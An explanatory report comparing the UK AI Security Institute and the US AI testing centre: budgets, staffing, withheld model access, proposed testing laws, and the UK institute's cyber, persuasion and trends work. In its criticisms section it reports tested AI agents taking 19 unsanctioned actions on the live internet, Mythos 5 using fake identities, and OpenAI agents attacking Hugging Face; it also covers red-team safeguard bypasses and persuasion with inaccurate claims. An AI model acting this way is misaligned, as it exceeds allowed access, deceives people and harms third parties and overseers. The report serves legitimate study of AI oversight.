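The Financial Times broke the story the following week. Anthropic had not previously left the institute out of pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards than Anthropic's ordinary models, and only approved partners can use it. Anthropic described it as its most advanced model for the life sciences and cybersecurity, two of the areas that Kyle had told the institute to concentrate on.

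Anthropic has given no direct explanation. It declined to comment to the Financial Times, but in the week of the launch it had said that it was working with the US government to widen access for partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* relayed these details in Russian from the newspaper's report. Some British officials suspected that the US administration had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, but nobody had confirmed this.

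The events of the summer make that suspicion plausible. In June the US government barred foreigners from using Mythos and Fable after it discovered a way around their safeguards, and Anthropic took its most advanced models off the world market for several weeks. After that, the company might well keep a new model from a foreign government, whether or not Washington asked it to.

Another possible motive is annoyance at the institute, which in July had found Mythos 5 using fake identities in a cyber test. But IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not linked its decision to those findings. The first users of Mythos 5.1 were also all vetted American organisations, and annoyance at the institute would not explain why Anthropic left out everyone else abroad.

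The government avoided a public quarrel. When Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report at Prime Minister's Questions, Burnham answered that AI posed risks to national security and could also make the country safer. In a statement quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, the Cabinet Office called the institute the best-funded in the world and mentioned continuing work with Anthropic and the test of GPT-6 Astra, but did not mention Mythos 5.1. Officials were more worried in private, and a government source told the Financial Times that they feared the start of a trend in which the institute would no longer see the newest models. The newspaper had reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the effects of losing access to such models.

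The test of GPT-6 Astra shows that no general American ban was in force in early September. But on 25 September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. If so, this would be Anthropic's second refusal within a month. Since then, neither Anthropic nor the government appears to have announced that the institute has received Mythos 5.1.

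The institute had the staff and money to test both models in September, but it tested only the one whose developer agreed.

### Should Parliament make testing compulsory?

Labour promised comprehensive AI legislation under the previous prime minister, Keir Starmer, and lawyers had expected a dedicated bill since 2024. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* pointed out that no such bill has appeared under Starmer or Burnham. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), one speaker attributed the delay to a fear of impeding growth and said the government was legislating on cybersecurity but had hesitated to do the same for AI safety.

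Pressure for a law grew on 14 September, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill and a single regulator with enforcement powers. The committee found that existing laws deal mainly with the people who use AI rather than those who design it, and that regulators have no power to test systems before release, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI*. Because the committee's concerns include privacy and the right to challenge decisions made with AI, the regulator it proposes would have a much wider remit than the institute, which stopped working on bias in 2025.

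On 23 September Narayan (2026) told the chair of the business committee that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He also denied sending his cabinet colleagues a letter about AI regulation the week before. Two weeks later Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

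On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a more detailed plan, *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The plan praises the institute's work but lists ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of any statutory power to get access to models. It warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

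According to Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants a regulator, separate from the institute, with the power to require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and prohibit a release. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules.

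Supporters of the voluntary system argue that a willing company can lend the testers its engineers and repair a fault within days, whereas a company under a legal order may hand over only what the law requires. A law can also go out of date when the models change every few months. The repairs that Narayan described partly support this argument. But nobody has compared voluntary and compulsory tests of similar models, so it is hard to know how much depth or speed testing would lose under a law. The present system also doesn't provide information about training, so its access is not especially deep either.

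A voluntary system also lets companies refuse when a test matters most. A developer gains least from an outside test when it is racing a competitor or expects a bad result, and a company that submits its model may lose time to one that doesn't. This may be why some developers want rules that bind everyone. At the October hearing, Booth-Smith said voluntary commitments were not enough, even though Anthropic had withheld a model six weeks earlier. Duff Gordon also supported some compulsory rules, starting with incident reporting. Owen Larter of Google DeepMind would say only that his company's priority was standards, while Rob Sherman of Meta stressed that Britain already had regulators for particular sectors.

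Keeping the regulator separate is meant to preserve the institute's good relations with the companies, but it may not. If a test by the institute can lead the regulator to ban a model, the developer has as much reason to be guarded as if the institute could ban the model itself. The regulator would also need expertise in frontier models, so it would have to recruit from the small group of people the institute already struggles to attract, or rely on the institute's technical judgement.

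A British law would also have limited reach because most of the leading developers are based in the United States or China. Parliament could forbid them to sell an untested model in Britain, and most would probably accept a test rather than lose the market. That threat would have achieved little with Mythos 5.1, which went first to American organisations and had no British launch to block. If the US government had forbidden Anthropic to share the model, a British order to submit it would have forced the company to break one country's law or the other's. A testing law would help most with models that companies want to sell widely in Britain. For the others, the government would need an agreement with the United States.

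In September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a Private Member's Bill that goes further and would prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. According to Mondaq, it is unlikely to progress far without the government's support. The government has also rejected a "kill switch", a power to shut down a model in an emergency.

### Scrutiny by Parliament

Parliament can question the institute and the ministers responsible for it, but in 2026 this did not go smoothly. On 8 July, Narayan and two other ministers gave evidence to the Commons Business and Trade Committee in the last session of its inquiry into AI and work (transcript of *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). The committee also asked that month to meet the institute.

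The committee waited almost two months for a reply. The institute then proposed a date in the recess for the party conferences, when the MPs would be away. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, complained in a letter to de Zoete dated 7 September 2026 that this was not how public institutions should work with Parliament (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). He asked for an answer by 15 September and sent a copy to Narayan. The institute was changing both its department and its director that summer, which gives it some excuse but doesn't explain the choice of date.

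The institute's move to the Cabinet Office has made it less clear which MPs should oversee it. Byrne's committee took the name of the enlarged business department, and its formal task is to examine that department's spending, administration and policy, not the Cabinet Office's. The committee can still invite the institute's director, but someone also needs to check the institute's spending each year, and each committee could easily leave that to the other.

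On 22 September the committee invited the institute and four developers to a hearing and published its letters to the companies. One question in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) was whether testing before release should be a legal requirement. De Zoete and Little appeared on 13 October, five weeks after Byrne's complaint. Geoffrey Irving spoke on an earlier panel. The witness list for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) describes him as co-founder and chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution, so he appears to have left his post as the institute's chief scientist.

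The committee began a long-term inquiry into AI safety with that hearing and announced the inquiry the next day in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026). Regular hearings should make it easier to find out which models the institute has asked to test and which companies have refused. The government doesn't routinely publish either list, and MPs learned about Mythos 5.1 from a newspaper.

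## What has the UK institute produced with its money and staff?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested more than 30 advanced models in its first two years. Until December 2025 it shared the results mainly with other parts of government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Since then it has published much more, including a report on those two years of tests, a detailed cyber evaluation, a large experiment on persuasion and a letter to the prime minister. Ministers used some of this work within days, but its effect on the companies is harder to establish.

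### The cyber evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected users, including the institute. Six days later, the institute published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In one set of tests, the model had to break into a target system and retrieve hidden text. It succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

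Those tasks test single skills, whereas a real attacker has to combine many steps across several machines. The institute therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

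The simulation was easier than many real targets. It had no defenders and few of the usual defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. The testers also gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside, and could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system. But it got stuck in the office IT, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

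In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* quoted the results as 6 completed attempts out of 10 on The Last Ones and 3 out of 10 on Cooling Tower. The Cooling Tower result is more important because no model had completed it before. The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could easily be luck. If two equally good models complete 9 of 20 attempts between them, a gap at least that wide occurs by chance about 37% of the time.

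A model had now beaten both simulations within about a month, so they were less useful for telling the strongest models apart. The institute was already building harder simulations with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. An institute that wants to keep measuring cyber abilities has to keep paying for new simulations.

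A small team could probably afford to run the tests. Each attempt used up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so ten attempts used at most a billion. At a hypothetical average price of $5 per million tokens, that would cost at most $5,000. A small team would have more trouble finding engineers to build the simulated networks and security experts to judge how hard each step is. It would also need Anthropic's permission to use a model that wasn't on general sale, and earlier results to compare it with, which the institute has from tracking cyber abilities since 2023.

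### Two years of tests in the Frontier AI Trends Report

The institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* on 18 December 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the report's subjects as cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and AI's influence on people.

Models improved in every area that the institute tested. By 2025 they completed about half of the cyber tasks that the institute classes as apprentice level. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a figure of just over 10% for early 2024, and a UK government press release gives under 9% for 2023. In software engineering, the success rate on tasks that take a person an hour rose from below 5% to more than 40% in two years. Models also outperformed researchers with PhDs on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work.

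The trend that officials have cited most since then is the growth in the length of cyber tasks that models can complete without human direction. In the report, that length doubled about every eight months, a 2.8-fold increase per year. By February 2026, the doubling time had fallen to under five months with newer models, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. At that pace, task length would grow more than fivefold in a year.

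The report's findings on safeguards were more encouraging. The institute's red team needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules, but several hours for a later generation, about 40 times as long. Every system it tested still had some weakness, though, and protection varied widely between companies, so the 40-fold figure doesn't describe the whole industry. The testers also probably became more skilled between the two tests, in which case the safeguards improved by more than the figure suggests.

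In its work on loss of control, the institute found early signs of the abilities a model would need to act on its own, but only in tightly controlled experiments. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that none of the models behaved harmfully of its own accord. That finding looked less reassuring seven months later, after the institute's tests went wrong.

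The full version of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) names more than 40 contributors, about three times the 14 researchers the taskforce had in 2023. But a small or new team would mainly lack time. Identifying a trend takes comparable tests of many models over several years, and a government that opens an institute in 2026 will have no results of its own from 2024. It can use other people's published results, but then it has to trust tests it didn't run.

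### The persuasion study

The institute has also studied whether AI can persuade people better than skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The institute funded the study, and five of the eight authors work there. Three of those five also work at the University of Oxford.

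In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a person or an AI model, without being told which, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online participants to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The table shows how far each group shifted opinion compared with the control group.

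| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
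| AI models | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 |

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Making the AI write short replies at human speed had a much bigger effect than the coaching, and the AI then did no better than the coached debaters.

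Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage to the number of factual claims that AI can fit into a conversation, which was about 37 at full speed and 12 when slowed down. Inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21p and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by 7p. The claim that AI was "more than 3x" as effective comes from these figures, but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The gap of about 15p is more reliable. The firm had spent seven years raising money for this charity, but the study tested its canvassers only in text, where AI's speed helps it most.

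When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the political conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months. A single conversation therefore seems to do little lasting harm, although the study didn't test daily conversations with the same chatbot.

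This study is the easiest of the four outputs for a smaller institute to copy. It used commercial models, so it needed no special access. Participants earned about £12 an hour, which would have come to about £76,000 if each conversation took 20 minutes, including the questions. Bonuses for individual conversations add roughly £28,000. Even with wages and the preliminary tournament, the direct costs were probably well under £1 million. The harder part was finding researchers and engineers who could build a platform for live conversations and run experiments from October 2025 to May 2026. Much of that work could also happen at a university, as some of it did.

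### The letter to the prime minister

In the four-page letter of 29 November 2026, the institute's directors warned that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. They said that in recent months this had brought AI much closer to "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI without people. They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

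The directors drew on the institute's three years of tests and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers. The business magazine Inc. Russia reported some of the companies' figures. Claude did most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher directed AI agents that did almost six eight-hour days' worth of work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. Anthropic had not yet recorded any case of AI developing a new model fully autonomously.

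The warning applies even if AI never replaces researchers completely. If AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check them, and mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. Pre-deployment testing could then come too late or not happen at all.

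The directors called their conclusion highly uncertain. They noted that shortages of processing power or new training data could slow progress, as could AI's difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. They also acknowledged that many of the figures came from the developers' own assessments, which is the letter's main weakness. The number of hours that agents work doesn't show how useful the work is, and a company may want to use that number to impress investors. The institute's own cyber tests are independent evidence that models are improving quickly, but they don't measure how much of a company's research AI can do.

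Burnham quoted the letter in Parliament the next day, when he announced the cabinet committee on AI, and had it published that afternoon. 10 Downing Street said he had already spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before the date on the letter. He had also been talking to the institute in those days, so the letter may have recorded advice he had already received. The institute also promised draft voluntary standards within weeks, covering the monitoring of frontier models, openness about automated research, and risk management.

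A small team could write four pages like these, but it would be less likely to get the companies' internal data, and without its own tests it could do little more than repeat what the companies told it. The letter's effect also depended on a prime minister willing to act on it. American officials with the same evidence might have had less effect, because President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, a position the Associated Press contrasted with Burnham's warning.

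### Inspect and other shared tools

The institute also produces software. Its main tool, Inspect, is an open-source program for running evaluations, released in May 2024. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a way of scoring the answers, and Inspect runs the test and records the results. By January 2025 it was popular with companies and governments that wanted to assess AI risks, according to ПульсХаб's *Внутри смелого эксперимента Великобритании в области безопасности искусственного интеллекта* (2025), a Russian retelling of a Time magazine profile.

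Inspect saves a new institute months of programming. It also makes results easier to compare, because two institutes can run the same test in the same way. But it doesn't supply a simulated company network, confidential test questions or access to an unreleased model, so the institute still has to build or obtain these.

The institute also shares some of its research data. Hackenburg and colleagues published their analysis code, the data behind their results and 24 example conversations. They withheld the other transcripts under an institute policy, partly because the conversations often contain personal information and partly because someone could use them to train a more persuasive model.

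### What the work has changed

The institute's clearest effects are on the government itself. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that by 16 April 2026, three days after the Mythos evaluation, ministers had sent business leaders an open letter about AI and cyber-attacks. The technology secretary and the security minister cited the institute's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model, according to the law firm Wiggin's summary, *Cyber security government publishes open letter to businesses*.

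In the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*, ministers gave familiar advice. They recommended Cyber Essentials, an existing certificate for basic security, and a free warning service from the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute had also recommended Cyber Essentials in its evaluation. Its finding made the advice more urgent, but the letter alone doesn't show that any company improved its defences.

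The institute may also have influenced other governments. The May 2026 New York Times report on the institute described its work as a blueprint for them and said the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules with "some similarities" to the British approach. Similarity is weak evidence of influence, though, because any government that tests models will do some of the same things.

Most of the evidence about developers comes from the government. Narayan told Parliament about vulnerabilities that companies dealt with before release, and the government made a similar claim in December 2025. Both claims are plausible, and the institute's red team now takes longer to get past some models' safeguards. But companies also have their own security staff and commercial reasons to improve, so the longer times don't show how much of the improvement is due to the institute. A list of faults,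 with the dates on which the institute reported them and retested the repairs, would be much stronger evidence, and it could leave out technical details that would help attackers.

It is even harder to show that the institute has changed a release. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general sale, but it announced this on 7 April, before the institute had published anything about the model. The institute may have warned the company privately. Anthropic also had its own obvious reason, having found that the model could detect flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

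### Criticisms and the incident of July 2026

In October 2026, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose, and described it as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew. A common criticism is that developers can ignore its findings. The institute's defenders can point to the April letter, which shows that the findings are useful even when a developer does nothing, because ministers can warn the people a model puts at risk so that they can protect themselves. This works better against cyber-attacks, where a company can update its software, than against biological weapons, where the public can do very little.

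Another complaint is that the institute keeps too much private. According to ПульсХаб, by the beginning of 2025 it had tested 16 models but rarely published the results or said whether companies had acted on them. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how to get past a safeguard would help attackers, but that doesn't justify hiding which models the institute has tested or whether a company fixed a fault. The institute has since answered part of the criticism by publishing its trends report and the Mythos results, though outsiders still can't tell how representative the published results are.

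The most awkward criticism concerns the institute's own tests. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, across 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). The finding that Mythos 5 had used fake identities in a cyber test that month probably comes from the same runs. Giving a capable model internet access exposes people to risk who never agreed to take part in the test, and an institute that advises companies on keeping AI under control has to be able to control the models it tests.

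In its defence, the institute discovered behaviour that a more restricted test might have missed. Testers can't observe what a model would do with internet access if it has none. The institute can study this on a simulated internet, or on the real one with tight limits and someone ready to stop the run. Both options take more staff, which is a problem for small institutes that want to test AI agents. One engineer with Inspect and a commercial model could set up such a test without being able to contain it.

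It is less clear what the institute changed in its own testing afterwards. In October it published technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models, according to *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026). The timing suggests that the summer's incidents contributed to the guidance. The institute's own incident may not have been the main influence, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that same month.

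On 4 September, the chair of a Commons committee asked ministers, in a letter published by UK Parliament, how confident they were that developers' pre-release evaluations were robust enough. The question was about the OpenAI incident, but MPs could reasonably put it to the institute too, by asking who can stop a test while it is running, how quickly they would notice a problem, and whether anyone outside the institute has checked the new arrangements.

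## Why has the US centre so much less money than the UK institute?

The US centre gets up to $10 million a year from Congress, about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget. It is a small unit inside a larger agency, and Congress decides its funding each year but has not passed a law setting out its duties. The public sees less of its work partly because it has less money, but also because in 2026 it lost two directors and the White House told it to stop publishing its assessments of AI models.

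### The budget and how Congress sets it

The centre received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The figure for fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, is a maximum, because the statement that Congress attached to the budget allows the centre "up to $10,000,000", as quoted by Federal Budget IQ.

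The one-eighth comparison comes from Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) and is consistent with the UK institute's current budget of about $80 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) puts the UK institute's budget at almost six times the US centre's. It counts about $15 million for the centre this year, including half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies. It also appears to use the older UK budget of £66 million, or $88 million. The loan covers only two years, so one-eighth is the better guide to the centre's regular funding.

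The table compares the sums now under discussion with a UK budget of $80 million.

| Annual sum for the US centre | What it is | Share of the UK budget |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Money from Congress, fiscal year 2026 | 13% |
| $15 million | The same, plus half of the loan | 19% |
| $20 million | Limit in the bill to put the centre into law (H.R. 9363) | 25% |
| $27 million | The president's request for fiscal year 2027 | 34% |
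| $100 million | Withdrawn amendment to the bill | 125% |

The gap could soon widen. If the UK institute gets about £100 million ($133 million) a year from April 2027, it would have about 13 times as much as a US centre with $10 million.

The centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Congress funds NIST through an annual law that also covers the Justice Department and several science agencies. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for members, explains that NIST's money goes into separate accounts for research, industrial programmes and buildings. The centre's $10 million comes from the AI line in the research account and is about 0.5% of the $1.85 billion NIST received for 2026.

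The president can only ask Congress for a different amount, and in April 2026 the Trump administration did. In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the agency requested $27 million for the centre, up from a base of $11 million. AI was the only programme for which NIST wanted an increase, in a budget that would otherwise fall by more than half. (Two-thirds of that fall would come from ending one-off projects that Congress had added.)

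Congress doesn't seem to have agreed to the increase yet. On 30 November, two months into fiscal year 2027, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV still put the centre's allocation at about $10 million a year. The House's 2027 spending bill would cut the Commerce Department's budget by $981 million, according to Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee, who oppose the bill. That would leave little room for new money unless members protect the centre's funding.

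This process explains much of the funding gap with Britain. British ministers planned the institute's budget four years ahead and then added to it in one announcement. Supporters of the US centre have to secure its funding again every year, in competition with everything else in the same law.

NIST also gives the centre help that the $10 million doesn't include. NIST's budget line for AI was $56 million in 2026, so roughly $45 million paid for other AI work. Some of that work takes place in its Information Technology Laboratory, which NIST (2026) showed next to the centre in a March presentation. NIST's staff work with the centre on guidelines and voluntary standards, and the agency presumably handles the payroll, legal advice and buildings that a separate body would have to pay for. But the $45 million shouldn't count as part of the centre's budget, because it doesn't pay for the centre's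 tests of frontier models.

More money would not automatically lead to more testing either. In 2025 NIST had $51 million for AI but committed only $38 million of it, and it had the equivalent of 67 full-time AI staff for 81 posts. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, so the centre may have had no trouble spending its own share. But they suggest that hiring can limit the work even when money is available.

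### How many people work there

The best estimate of the US centre's staff is about 30 people. NIST's budget doesn't list them separately, but NIST had the equivalent of 82 full-time employees on all its AI work in 2026, so the centre must have fewer than that. Transformer reported in July that the UK institute had more than three times the centre's staff. If that comparison used the UK institute's 100 or so technical staff, the centre had at most about 33 people. If it used a larger total, the centre could also be larger. The Associated Press has since reported departures.

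NIST expects new employees at the centre to cost about $200,000 each, including benefits. At that rate, a staff of 30 would cost $6 million of the $10 million budget, leaving $4 million for compute, contractors and everything else.

The $27 million request would roughly double the centre. It includes 34 new posts, 29 of them with technical titles such as AI evaluations scientist or senior cyber offence specialist. NIST budgeted salaries of about $144,000 to $169,000 for these 29, while the UK institute pays up to about $195,000. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that recruiting such experts for "tours of duty", as the UK institute does, would take more resources.

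The centre is small, but Transformer describes its technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. The centre's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning language models.

### What the three names changed

The centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Leading companies agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow the administration's guidelines on testing and transparency.

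Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. "Safety" disappeared from the name, but testing and voluntary agreements remained among its duties. The new element was commercial. NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, its official page at the time, called it "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. By March 2026, NIST was listing five focus areas for the centre:

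- the spread of AI through the American economy
- an international environment that favours American AI
- competition with China
- the secure use of American AI
- the protection of American AI from adversaries

None of these mentions people losing control of AI, which the UK institute still studies. The list may understate the centre's research, since the centre still employs a head of AI safety.

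By October 2026 the centre was using its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean the centre now works only on systems far beyond human ability. According to its page on the NIST website, its tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and helping to secure American dominance of "SI standards". The duties seem to have changed less than the wording, because the March list already included the international environment.

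The British and American bodies have moved in opposite directions on freedom of speech. The UK institute stopped working on the subject in 2025. The American budget request for 2027 includes $5 million for research and published evaluations to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values".

H.R. 9363 would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, objected to a new name in an earlier bill, which she also thought gave the institute too little money. She warned that renaming it could cause confusion at home and abroad, FedScoop reported. The first version of H.R. 9363 itself uses both names, with the proposed one in the main text and the old one in the table of contents.

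### Agreements with developers

The centre's agreements with companies are voluntary, as in Britain, and let it test their frontier models and give them feedback. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the centre since the Biden administration. On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

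The US centre's location gives it an advantage that no foreign institute has. Most leading developers are American companies, and they need good relations with a government that can restrict their exports. The US government can also object when they share a model with a foreign institute, as some British officials suspected it did with Mythos 5.1. It does not have the same reason to keep a model from its own testers.

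But being close to the companies and to the government's real powers hasn't given the centre much influence. In June, the Commerce Department, the centre's parent, issued the formal decision to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and Chris Fall, then the centre's director, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer concluded that the tests had little effect on the decision, which senior officials and business leaders were fighting over. No law obliges the companies or the rest of the government to listen to the centre.

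The UK institute also appears to produce more than the US centre. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the UK institute had discovered, and none from the US centre. The reports are useful evidence because the companies wrote them rather than the institutes, but the US centre may have found faults that it or the developer kept secret.

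### From April to November 2026

In April, the White House forced out the centre's director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. Some officials blamed his removal on the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times. Fall took over and resigned after a few months. The centre has had no permanent director since then, and the head of NIST has filled in.

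In May the White House told the centre to take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June White House officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. The centre continued to test models internally. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing, and a national-security memo from the same week did not mention the centre in its section on AI threats.

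The halt may not have been complete. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, so at least one assessment was published around the time of the order or later. Officials may have treated it differently because assessing a released Chinese model is less sensitive than assessing an unreleased American one.

The order also conflicted with the administration's budget request. Two months earlier, NIST had asked for a budget increase to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027, and said it would publish four without it.

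In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press. By then OpenAI had also called for more money and support for the centre. A developer might simply prefer a tester it knows to the security agencies, which could slow its releases.

On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters report based on the news site The Information, described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, at about the time of Burns's dismissal, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

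On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be the arrangement that The Information described or a looser version of it. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

### The bill to put the centre into law

Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced H.R. 9363 on 18 June 2026 with bipartisan support. A week later the House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to 0.

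The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation permits spending up to a set amount but doesn't provide the money, so the centre would still depend on the annual spending law. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" for the number of duties in the bill and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that he then withdrew the amendment and admitted that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also wanted a higher figure but feared that it would endanger the bill.

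A House rule contributed to this caution. According to Transformer, it prevents a bill from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's limit, which was $20 million. At the July hearing, Obernolte again suggested about $100 million and said that the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face showed how urgent the centre's work was.

As introduced, U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give the centre a firmer position but no power over companies. Several of its provisions bear on the problems of 2026:

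- The director would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send findings directly to the National Security Council.
- The director could publish evaluations but wouldn't have to.
- Information from a developer would stay confidential unless the developer agreed to release it, and no government could use it to regulate that developer.
- The centre could hire up to 15 experts outside the normal federal pay rules.

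Obernolte also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove the limit of 15. The committee did add work on AI agents and on AI that carries out AI research. The law would expire after five years.

The committee vote in June is the bill's last confirmed step. The full House and the Senate would both have to pass it for it to become law, and the Associated Press didn't mention such a law when it described the centre in November. If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

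### Underfunded, out of sight or gaining influence?

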